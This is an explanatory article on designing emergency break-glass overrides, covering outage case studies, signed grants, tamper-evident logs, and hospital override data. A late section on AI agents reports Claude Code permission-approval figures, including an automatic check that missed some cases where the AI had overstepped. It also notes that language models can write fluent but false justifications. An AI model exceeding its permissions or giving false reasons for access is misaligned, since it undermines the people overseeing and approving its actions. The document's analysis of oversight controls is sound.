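An override can be available 99.9% of the time and still be down whenever an engineer needs it. Suppose the shop's authorisation service is down for 8.8 hours a year, and the override is down for exactly the same hours because it reads its settings from the same store.

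### Three routes that depended on the failure

Cloudflare's WARP software sends traffic from a company's laptops and phones through Cloudflare's network, which applies the company's rules. Administrators have an emergency override that disconnects the devices from that network. Hartman and Desai report that the override was unavailable in June 2025 because it relied on Workers KV, the data store whose failure had disrupted the devices' connections.

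Cloudflare now offers a version that should avoid this. With *External Emergency Disconnect*, the customer runs a small web server outside Cloudflare, and the devices check it for an instruction to disconnect. They reach the server by IP address, so they don't need a DNS lookup. Cloudflare specifies that a device changes its state only if it receives a valid instruction, so an attacker who blocks the server can prevent a disconnection but can't cause one. The customer could still recreate the old fault by putting the server's controls behind a Cloudflare login.

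Google had a similar problem with a physical safe. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company emailed thousands of employees on September 27, 2012, to say that the Wi-Fi password on its commuter buses had changed. The resulting traffic overwhelmed Google's internal password manager, first the main copy and then the backup. The password manager had never had an outage in its five years, and the on-call engineer had never repaired it.

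The password manager needed a smart card to restart. Engineers in Australia couldn't open the safe that held their cards, because its combination was in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination to the safe there, but the card from that safe produced an error message. The Australian team then spent an hour drilling their safe open, and their cards produced the same error. After another hour, the team realised that the cards were the wrong way round in the reader, even though its light was green, and turning one over ended the outage.

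Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021, began when a maintenance command disconnected its data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw from the internet if they can't reach the data centres, which usually means their own connection is faulty. This time they all withdrew at once, although they were still working. The loss of DNS broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate. Facebook's *out-of-band* network, a separate way to reach equipment when the main network fails, was down too.

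Accounts differ on how hard it was for staff to get into the buildings. Communications of the ACM, citing news reports, says engineers couldn't enter the data centres to fix the fault. Facebook describes a delay and doesn't mention broken door badges. It says the secure access procedures took extra time for the engineers it sent, because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even from inside. Both accounts could be true of different times that day.

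Facebook considers much better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. This is a reasonable defence of locked buildings and tamper-resistant equipment, but it doesn't explain why the out-of-band network failed along with the main one, since that failure had no obvious security benefit.

In each case, the repair depended on the failed system or on something that had failed with it. WARP's override relied on Workers KV, opening the safe in Australia required the password manager, and Facebook's tools relied on DNS. All three routes would probably have passed a test while those systems were working. To find such a dependency in advance, a company has to trace everything the override uses or test the override with the main system cut off.

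### Cloudflare's repair and the cost of wider access

Cloudflare uses its own login products to protect its infrastructure, so an outage can lock out the engineers who have to fix it. Until the repair programme that followed its outages in November and December 2025, only a handful of people could use its emergency routes, and those routes gave access to few tools. Cloudflare audited the tools engineers need to monitor, debug and change production systems. It then built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies.

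Small teams practised with the new routes before more than 200 staff took part in a drill across the engineering department on April 7, 2026. The drill is good evidence that many engineers have used the routes, but weaker evidence that the routes would work during a real outage, because Cloudflare hasn't reported how long staff took to get in or whether it switched off the normal login products beforehand.

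Giving more people access also gives thieves more logins to steal. Suppose each person with emergency access has a 1% chance of having their login stolen in any year. The chance that at least one login is stolen is then about 5% a year with five people and 87% with 200. The chance of reaching somebody quickly grows much more slowly, because if each person has a 70% chance of answering a call within ten minutes, five people already give a 99.8% chance that somebody answers.

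Those five people would also have to know how to repair whatever had broken. If each of 18 services needed five different specialists, Cloudflare would need 90 people. It could limit the damage from a stolen login by letting each person's login reach only the service they specialise in.

People with wide access also make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues warn that broad emergency access often bypasses safety checks. They suggest that an administrator reversing a bad change in an emergency send her commands through a closely monitored proxy, which can restrict her to the relevant machines and require a colleague to approve each command.

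### A login that outlasts the outage

*Design for Recovery* (Joyner, McCune and colleagues), another chapter of the Google book, says that emergency access credentials can't come from single sign-on or an outside identity provider unless the company has a replacement with few dependencies. The replacement may be less convenient, but its access policies must be just as strong.

Credentials that expire quickly are normally good practice, but Joyner and colleagues call them a "time bomb" in a long outage. Suppose an engineer's emergency login lasts 12 hours and she renews it at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. If the renewal service fails at 8:50 a.m., she has ten minutes to fix the service before her login expires. Joyner and colleagues would make the credential last longer than any outage the company expects, and accept the extra security risk.

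Microsoft similarly advises customers of Entra, its login service, to keep at least two emergency administrator accounts that exist only in Entra, so that they still work if the customer's own identity provider fails. Each account should use a passkey on a physical security key, or a certificate. The method should differ from the one administrators normally use, so that, for example, a phone network failure that blocks the usual login codes doesn't also block the emergency accounts. Customers should keep the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places and make sure that automatic clean-up doesn't delete them for lack of use.

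Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* differs on one point, recommending strong random passwords and exempting at least one account from multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The passkey is better because it meets Microsoft's multi-factor requirement without a phone, and a thief who has only a password can't use the account.

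Microsoft also wants the emergency accounts to hold the administrator role permanently. These are the always-active accounts that Bistolfi and colleagues object to. Microsoft's reason is that a company can lock itself out if every administrator needs approval to activate a role and no approver is active. But the accounts don't protect a company if Entra itself fails, because the engineer still has to log in through Entra.

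The shop can give the credential and the permission different lifetimes, which avoids both a credential that has expired by the time it's needed and an account that is always active. An engineer's security key might work for years, but it wouldn't let her change anything until she and a colleague used their keys to sign a grant that lasts 30 minutes.

### A separate path and a separate copy

The engineer also has to reach the broken system. According to Joyner and colleagues, Google puts self-contained emergency services on equipment racks in many places. In a global outage, at least some engineers should still be able to reach each rack, repair what they can and work outwards from there. They may not know where help is most urgent, and regions may end up in different states, but they can start without waiting for the whole network to recover.

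The shop could keep the last three signed policies and the emergency rule on a small machine with its own mobile connection, instead of running its own racks around the world, as long as that connection doesn't go through the shop's ordinary login system. Microsoft recommends that a device used for emergency login have two network paths that don't fail together, such as the building's Wi-Fi and a mobile provider.

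Engineers also need a way to talk to each other. Joyner and colleagues recommend a chat service with as few dependencies as possible. They mention phone conferences as a fallback but point out that many now run over the internet.

Staff also need to be able to read their emergency runbooks (step-by-step instructions) during the outage. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* tells companies to store them away from the agent systems and give on-call staff offline copies. In this guidance, "break-glass" mostly means people doing the agents' work by hand. The shop needs one runbook for restoring the authorisation service and another for paying urgent refunds without agents. Each should include the credentials, main and backup contacts, expected completion times and conditions for returning to normal. AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people know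 how to carry out.

### Two signatures without a server

If approvers can't log in to the approval website, they can use signatures to approve requests offline. Before any outage, the shop stores the emergency rule and the public keys of its on-call engineers on the machine that holds its policies. In an emergency, one engineer writes a request to restore policy 41 and signs it with her security key. She sends the file to a colleague, who reads it and signs the same text. The machine checks both signatures and confirms that they belong to two different people on its list.

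The engineers can send the file over an ordinary chat service or carry it on a memory stick, because any change to the text would make the signatures invalid. But they have to trust the computers on which they read it, because a hijacked laptop could display "restore policy 41" while sending the key "raise the refund limit" to sign. Microsoft therefore requires a designated secure workstation for emergency accounts, which is sensible here too.

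An offline list of engineers can be out of date, so if the shop dismisses someone during an outage, the machine may accept her signature until it receives a new list. She would still need a colleague to sign, which reduces the risk. Microsoft recommends updating the list of authorised people and changing the combinations of safes whenever someone with access leaves.

### Expiry without a reliable clock

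The machine that accepts a 30-minute grant shouldn't depend on another service for the time. Its own clock might be wrong, or an attacker who controls the network might set it back to keep an old grant valid. Joyner and colleagues suggest measuring elapsed time, which doesn't require the correct time of day. The machine starts a countdown when the grant arrives and refuses further use after 30 minutes.

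A countdown has two weaknesses. The first is that if it restarts from 30 minutes whenever the machine reboots, an attacker could keep a grant valid by repeatedly crashing the machine. A reboot should therefore cancel the grant, even though the engineers may then have to sign a new one. The second is that each machine starts counting when it receives the file, so if the shop has ten machines, someone could deliver the same file to the tenth hours later and it would still work. Naming one machine in the grant prevents this.

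The machine must also refuse an old grant that someone presents again next month. The shop can give every emergency a number and include it in the grant. When the engineers close emergency 7, the machine moves to 8 and never goes back, so nobody can reuse a grant for 7. Joyner and colleagues use similar numbers, called epochs, and warn that an attacker with temporary control could advance the epoch to its maximum and do lasting damage. They propose a very large counter that can advance at most once a second. A 64-bit counter would take billions of years to run out at that rate.

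Some systems use certificates without expiry dates, including Google's internal ALTS security system. Google instead sends out lists of valid and revoked serial numbers, and can stop sending them while engineers investigate a fault. Joyner and colleagues consider a credential without an expiry date safer than switching off certificate checks, as some engineers do in a crisis.

### Logs, alarms and new keys

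The outage may also stop the central log, as Cloudflare found in June 2025. The machine that carries out the shop's repair should therefore write its own log and send it to the central log later. It should also reserve disk space for emergency entries, so that a backlog of ordinary ones doesn't block them.

A local log is easier to tamper with, because the engineer who used the override may control the machine. One protection is a *hash chain*. For each entry $e_n$, the machine calculates a short fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

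$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

If someone changes the third entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Someone with full control of the machine could recalculate all the fingerprints, or delete the last few entries and leave a valid but shorter chain. The machine should send the latest fingerprint to the second engineer's phone after each action, so that an auditor can compare it with the log.

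The entries have to be specific enough to check. Barrett and colleagues prefer an entry with the exact fingerprint of the configuration an engineer installed, because a record that she opened a command line doesn't show what she did there.

Every use of the override should set off an alarm. Microsoft's sample alert for emergency accounts fires at the highest severity on any login and notifies other administrators by email or text. The alert relies on Entra sending its login records to a monitoring service, so it may arrive late or not at all during an outage. The shop could also have the repair machine send a text message through its own mobile connection. That message should go to someone who isn't taking part in the repair, such as the head of security.

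After the emergency, the shop should replace any secret that someone could have copied. Packt, a publisher of technical books, advises resetting emergency credentials after use. A password from the safe needs replacing because several people may have read it. A physical security key is much harder to copy, so it may not need replacing unless someone lost it or used it on a suspect computer. If the shop issues new keys, it should test them before destroying the old ones, or it may not discover that they don't work until the next outage.

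### Practising with the main system cut off

Google's engineers had the right smart cards for some time before they realised how to use them. Joyner and colleagues warn that unfamiliar tools and stress can make an emergency route useless even when the technology works. They want emergency steps to resemble normal ones as closely as possible. Google, for example, added an emergency mode to extensions for Chrome, the browser its engineers already use for remote access.

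For software releases, Joyner and colleagues go further and recommend using the normal release system at full speed in an emergency. Engineers already know how to use that system, but it may share the fault that caused the outage. In a footnote, Joyner and colleagues suggest that if an emergency method works well, often because it has few dependencies, it should become the standard method. The shop could do this by also using its two-signature tool for ordinary policy releases. Engineers would then use the tool every week, and a repair during an outage would differ from an ordinary release mainly in which rule permitted it.

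Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Each test should include a real login and administrative task, and confirm that the alarm goes off. AWS recommends walking through the runbooks without executing the steps every quarter, and holding full drills in a non-production environment twice a year. A test environment may have its own working copy of every store, so a drill there could easily miss a dependency like the one that disabled WARP's override.

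The shop can test the real route with little risk. At a quiet hour, it can block the repair machine's connections to the authorisation service, the identity provider and DNS. Two engineers then use their offline instructions to sign a grant and restore the policy that is already in force, so a successful test changes nothing for customers. If the machine needs one of the blocked services, the engineers can reconnect it and fix the problem.

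Facebook's experience suggests that drills help most with the failures they simulate. It regularly takes a service, data centre or whole region offline in "storm" exercises. These prepared its staff to restore services gradually after the 2021 outage, when a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes and a sudden jump of tens of megawatts in power use could have damaged equipment. The restart went well, but Facebook had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone, and that loss caused the access problems that slowed its engineers.

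### An invented outage, minute by minute

Suppose the shop has 300 agents that pay refunds and 20 that change its infrastructure, for example by adding servers. When no decision arrives, the gateways allow order lookups up to a limit per agent, queue refund requests and refuse everything else. Maya and Joe are the on-call engineers.

| Time | What happens | What the shop's systems still refuse |
|---|---|---|
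| 14:00 | Policy 42 arrives with a blank field and crashes every copy of the authorisation service | All refunds and all infrastructure changes |
| 14:05 | Outside monitors have received no decision for five minutes and call Maya and Joe | The same, including a repair that an infrastructure agent has drafted |
| 14:12 | Maya declares emergency 7 | The same, and Maya's own attempt to restore policy 41 |
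| 14:18 | Maya and Joe sign a 30-minute grant for Maya to restore policy 41, and the head of security gets a text | Any other change by Maya, and all refunds and changes by agents |
| 14:22 | Maya restores policy 41, and the service starts to recover | The same |
| 14:26 | The service answers a set of test requests correctly, and Maya closes the grant | Any further emergency change, and all refunds and changes by agents |
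| 14:30 | 30 refund agents return | Refunds by the other 270, and all infrastructure changes |
| 14:45 | 120 more refund agents return | Refunds by the other 150, and all infrastructure changes |
| 15:00 | The last 150 refund agents return, and the gateways start to release the queue | All infrastructure changes |
| 16:00 | The infrastructure agents return | Policy 42, and any grant signed for emergency 7 |

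The trigger at 14:05 follows one of AWS's examples, where the agent infrastructure has been completely unavailable for five minutes. AWS wants triggers like this so that staff don't lose time debating whether to act. The monitors run outside the shop's own systems and call the engineers by phone. The monitors can't start the emergency themselves, because a person has to make that decision.

Maya can't open the company's online instructions because they are behind the normal login, so she uses the copy on her laptop. Because the agent's draft could be wrong or malicious, she checks it against the logs before asking Joe to sign.

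The grant covers one action on one machine. Maya can repeat the restoration if the first attempt fails, because the result is the same each time. If the repair takes longer than 30 minutes, the machine stops accepting the grant at 14:48 and both engineers have to sign again. This gives Joe a chance to ask whether the plan is working. The service's list of revoked agents stays in force throughout.

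The test requests at 14:26 include the usual $500 and $2,000 refunds. Policy 41 should refuse the $2,000 refund. Without that request, Maya might mistake a service that allows everything for a healthy one.

If each refund agent normally makes eight requests an hour, the fleet makes 40 a minute. By 14:30, 1,200 refunds are waiting. Another 840 join them by 15:00 because some agents are still on hold, bringing the total to 2,040. If the gateways release 20 old requests a minute from then on, on top of normal traffic, the last customer waits until 16:42, more than two hours after the repair. If the shop instead let all the agents return at 14:30, the load might crash the service again. Each old request needs a new authorisation, so if an attacker caused the outage to get a $2,000 refund paid, policy 41 still blocks it.

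The infrastructure agents return last because one of them was adding servers when the service crashed. Before they return, an engineer compares the servers that exist with that agent's records and finishes or cancels the half-done work.

The next morning, someone who took no part in the repair compares the machine's log with the last fingerprint on Joe's phone. She checks that Maya made only the change the grant allowed, that the text reached the head of security and that emergency 7 is closed. The repair took four minutes once Maya had permission, but the second signature came 13 minutes after the phone call, so more practice with the signing tool might shorten the next outage. Policy 42 stays blocked until an engineer fills in the blank field and the corrected version passes the test requests.

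## Whether overrides stay rare

Maya and Joe used the shop's override because the authorisation service had crashed. A month later, one of them might use it because getting a policy change approved takes two days. If their colleagues start doing the same, the override becomes routine and the normal rules stop mattering. Hospitals have faced this problem for at least 20 years, because doctors and nurses often need a patient record that their role doesn't normally let them open.

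### Norwegian hospitals

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the access logs of a hospital records system that relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used the exceptions so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that they had become routine. Auditing the log for misuse wasn't feasible because it was huge and most of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative. The informative reasons still showed which everyday needs the normal rules had missed.

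*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Apparently about 45% of users did this.

The usual explanation is that medical care is hard to predict. A patient may receive several diagnoses before the right one and move between departments each time, so staff who had no reason to see the record in the morning may need it by the afternoon. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, concludes that access rules should be based on the process of care rather than mainly on a person's job.

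Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, reports more precise figures from earlier work by Røstad. Eight hospitals in central Norway had two kinds of exception, a general one for legitimate needs that the rules hadn't foreseen and a separate one for emergencies. In one month, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record views. They used the emergency one 67 times, or about twice a day across all eight hospitals. (Hystad gives this as 0.07% of views, but the other figures imply about 0.02%.)

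Use of the emergency route stayed rare, even though exceptions as a whole did not. One likely reason is that the general exception covered the everyday cases. Another is that emergency access takes more effort. Norwegian systems commonly make the user type a reason, re-enter a password and repeat the procedure for each part of the record. The shop could likewise give its engineers a separate, reasonably quick way to request unusual access when there is no emergency. If the emergency override is the only way round a bad rule, people will use it whenever the rule wrongly blocks them.

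Using the general exception also became a habit. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, staff used it for about 15% of the documents they opened, and a third of its heaviest users didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called it irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

Reviewing that many exceptions by hand is nearly impossible. At five minutes each, the 54,096 would take about 4,500 hours a month, enough work for 28 full-time reviewers. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student thesis, simulated the task and found that reviewing even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job at a big hospital. It predicted that rules based on decisions about a patient's care would help. Norway introduced such rules, but Hystad's survey of users and administrators found that staff still needed many exceptions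 and that nobody followed up the logs systematically.

Software can narrow the search for misuse. In a pilot at hospitals in Oslo, a program scored about 7.3 million record views against eight suspicious patterns. It gave 150 views an especially high score, and clinic managers pursued 29 of those further. The 29 cases are a poor guide to how common misuse was, because the program could find only misuse that fitted one of its patterns.

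### Porto and Buenos Aires

São João hospital in Porto tried to make people think before they used an override. Portuguese law lets only certain specialists see genetic test results. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open a genetic report at the hospital saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, compares the logs from before and after the change.

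By the end of 2012, people outside the authorised group had made 5,608 attempts, going ahead in 55% of cases and giving up in 45%. Ferreira and colleagues count the 45% as unauthorised accesses that the warning prevented, but some were probably attempts that people abandoned and then restarted. One of the three heaviest users gave up 128 times and went ahead 131 times, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that people closed the window and tried again.

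The warning also did not change who read the reports. People outside the authorised group accounted for 84% of report openings before the warning and 84% of successful attempts after it, so the override was the usual way to open a genetic report.

The reasons users gave suggest why. In 40% of overrides, the user claimed urgency, and in 27% the user chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group". In the remaining third, users wrote their own reason, and about half of these reasons were that the user was the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. A hospital probably has no reason to keep a result from the doctor who ordered it. The heaviest users mostly gave the same reason every time. One claimed urgency in 134 of 137 overrides and may have done so out of habit.

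*Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, examines a much larger system at the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires. Staff there could open any record, but from July 2013 they had to justify access that didn't fit a set of rules, such as having an appointment with the patient. This was a routine prompt, not an emergency override. In a year, staff opened records 20.5 million times and had to give a reason 15% of the time, or about 8,400 times a day.

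Nonsense or unclear abbreviations made up 52% of the reasons staff typed themselves. In the second half of the year, fewer staff typed a reason. Alassia and colleagues think that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. A hospital that looked only at its list of reasons might have concluded that more staff were treating the patients whose records they opened.

But the readable answers were valuable. Nutrition staff, referrals and billing accounted for about 460,000 of them, roughly 15% of all the prompts that year. The hospital decided to base new rules on these answers and to keep a separate emergency button with quick follow-up by email.

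Neither study gives the share of accesses that anyone reviewed or judged improper. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether anyone at the hospital in Porto was checking the justifications, and if so, who and when. The two studies are good evidence that people override often, but they don't show how many do so for a bad reason.

### Three causes of frequent use

Frequent overrides can mean that normal permissions are too narrow, that the override is too easy to use or that nobody reviews its use, and each cause produces a different pattern of overrides.

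| Cause | What the logs show | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal permissions are too narrow | Many people with the same job override for the same task on ordinary days, and reviewers find most of the reasons sound | Give one team a narrow permission for that task and see whether its overrides stop |
| The override is too easy | People override when they already had permission or could have asked for it, especially when the normal route is slow | Speed up the normal route, then add a step to the override |
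| Nobody reviews its use | The review field is blank, and a few people override more each month for the same vague reason | Review a random sample and tell staff about it |

The first two are easy to confuse because both produce many overrides for routine reasons. To separate them, the log needs to record whether the person could have done the same thing by the normal route and how long that would have taken. Porto's most convenient option mixed them up by covering both people who belong to the authorised group and people who should belong to it. Someone who belongs but still gets the warning has found a technical fault or an outdated list, while someone who should belong is complaining about the policy.

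The normal way to get a drug from a hospital medicine cabinet can be slow, and a nurse can override the cabinet to take the drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, links frequent overrides to queues, poor training and confusion about when an override is allowed. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions sooner, which would remove a reason to use the override without changing the override itself.

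The causes also reinforce one another. Narrow permissions produce thousands of overrides, reviewers can't keep up, and staff learn that any reason will do. A hospital in that position should probably fix the permissions first. Once legitimate work no longer requires an override, reviewers have fewer entries to check and can spot suspicious ones more easily. Adding steps to the override instead would mostly slow down people who are doing their jobs.

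### Paying for flexibility with audits

*Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) argues that a company can allow frequent overrides if it gives employees the right incentives. In the paper's economic model, each employee has a basic level of access and can *escalate*, which means opening more data without waiting for approval. Employees benefit when the extra access helps them take a business opportunity. The company later audits their escalations and penalises anyone who abused them.

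The idea came partly from a study of an investment bank. *A Longer Leash*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that between 50% and 90% of the bank's employees had more access than they should have had. Such companies have the opposite problem to Porto's. They avoid overrides by giving people generous permanent permissions that nobody has to justify. Zhao and Johnson find that escalation with audits can control both excessive and insufficient access.

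A much simpler version than theirs shows when this works. Suppose an employee would gain *g* from misusing the override, the company catches misuse with probability *p*, and the penalty costs the employee *F*. An employee who cares only about money will behave if

$$pF > g$$

If the shop audits one override in 20 and an audit detects misuse half the time, *p* is 2.5%. The penalty then has to cost more than $8,000 to deter someone who could sell a customer's details for $200. Losing a job would usually cost more than that. If the data is worth $500,000 to a thief, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, which no ordinary employee could pay. This supports Zhao and Johnson's warning against using escalation for a company's most sensitive information.

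The company also has to gain from the arrangement. Suppose each legitimate escalation saves the shop $30, each audit costs $40 and each misuse loses $5,000. Auditing one in 20 adds $2 to the average escalation. If *m* is the share of escalations that are misuse, flexible access beats refusal when

$$30(1-m) > 2 + 5{,}000m$$

This holds if fewer than about 1 escalation in 180 is misuse. Flexible access therefore suits data that many people have good reasons to open and few could profit from. Refusal is better if a single misuse would do very large or permanent harm, or if an auditor couldn't recognise misuse from the log.

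Penalties can also deter people from legitimate access. In one study that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the log would show it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them. An on-call engineer who fears an audit might hesitate for 20 minutes during an outage, so the shop should make clear that an honest mistake within the emergency scope won't count as abuse.

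### Why agents are different

Hospital staff are identifiable professionals who can lose their jobs or licences. Maya and Joe are in much the same position, so the hospital evidence and Zhao and Johnson's model apply reasonably well to them. But neither the evidence nor the model supports letting agents override their own permissions.

An agent has no salary or career to lose. Revoking its access after an audit limits further damage but doesn't deter it. In the model, *F* is close to zero, so no audit rate is high enough to deter misuse. The company can penalise the agent's owner or developer instead, which may encourage them to supervise it better, but neither of them makes the decision on each call.

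Delayed review, as in Povey's optimistic access control, also works poorly for agents, because an agent making 60 calls a minute could make 604,800 calls between weekly reviews.

Reviewers would also lose a useful warning sign. In Buenos Aires, nonsense in the reason field showed that people weren't taking the question seriously. A language model can write a fluent, specific reason for every request, whether or not it's true. The shop should therefore check an agent's explanation against the ticket, the order or the state of the service.

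The lesson about narrow permissions still applies. If 200 support agents keep asking to see delivery addresses and reviewers keep approving the requests, the policy probably needs a rule for delivery addresses. The shop can learn this from refused requests, without giving the agents an override.

### When people approve an agent's requests

If agents can't approve their own actions, people have to, and the figures on how often people say yes are discouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

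Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous one. In a coding study for Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

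Fatigue explains only part of this, since even the testers who saw the command early approved it about five times out of six. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, but in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped.

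These figures are weaker evidence about emergency overrides than about everyday approvals. A developer may see hundreds of mostly trivial prompts a day, while Joe might get four emergency requests a year. He also knows that something is badly wrong, has to sign with his own key and expects someone to check the result. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so people seem to look harder at rarer and larger decisions. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, so the gap between 39% and 3% overstates the difference in care.

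Anthropic's data on settings is closer to the fear that overrides will become common. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Users can do either at any time without giving a reason, much as staff in Norway could use the general exception. This suggests that many people will bypass a check if it interrupts them often enough and is easy to bypass.

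The main lesson for the shop is to avoid sending Joe too many approval requests. If he also had to approve every agent-proposed refund over $400, he might sign an emergency request with as little thought as the testers gave to the dangerous command. Routine approvals should look different from emergency ones and, where possible, go to other people.

### What to measure

The shop can tell whether its override is becoming routine from a few figures, which should leave out drills.

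- **Overrides per month.** The shop should record whether its outside monitors had detected an outage each time. Four overrides in a month with four outages may be fine, but four with no outages means that people are using the override for something else. It should also count how many different people used it, because one person's habit and a bad rule that affects everyone need different remedies.
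- **Share reviewed.** With only a handful of overrides a year, someone who took no part should review every one within a week. If there are too many for that, the sample has to be random. Reviewing 5% of overrides gives a 40% chance of catching at least one misuse by somebody who has misused the override ten times, but only a 5% chance if they have done it once.
- **Median duration.** Maya closed her 30-minute grant after eight minutes. If the median creeps up to 30, engineers are probably leaving grants to expire. The shop should track the longest one too, since a median of eight minutes can hide a grant that somebody renewed all weekend.
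- **Repeated reasons turned into normal permissions.** If the same reason appears three times in a quarter, the policy's owner should either write a normal rule for it or explain why not. The new rule should be as narrow as the need. Billing staff who need a patient's insurance number don't need the whole record, and a company that grants every repeated request in full will end up like the investment bank.

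Overrides can fall because people have found another way to get access. In Porto, the number of overrides with a typed reason fell by almost 60% in 2012. Ferreira and colleagues wondered whether people had become more careful, had switched to the preset reasons or were getting the results from paper files and other programs, where they wouldn't have to give a reason. If the shop's overrides drop to zero, the shop should check that engineers haven't started sharing an administrator's password.
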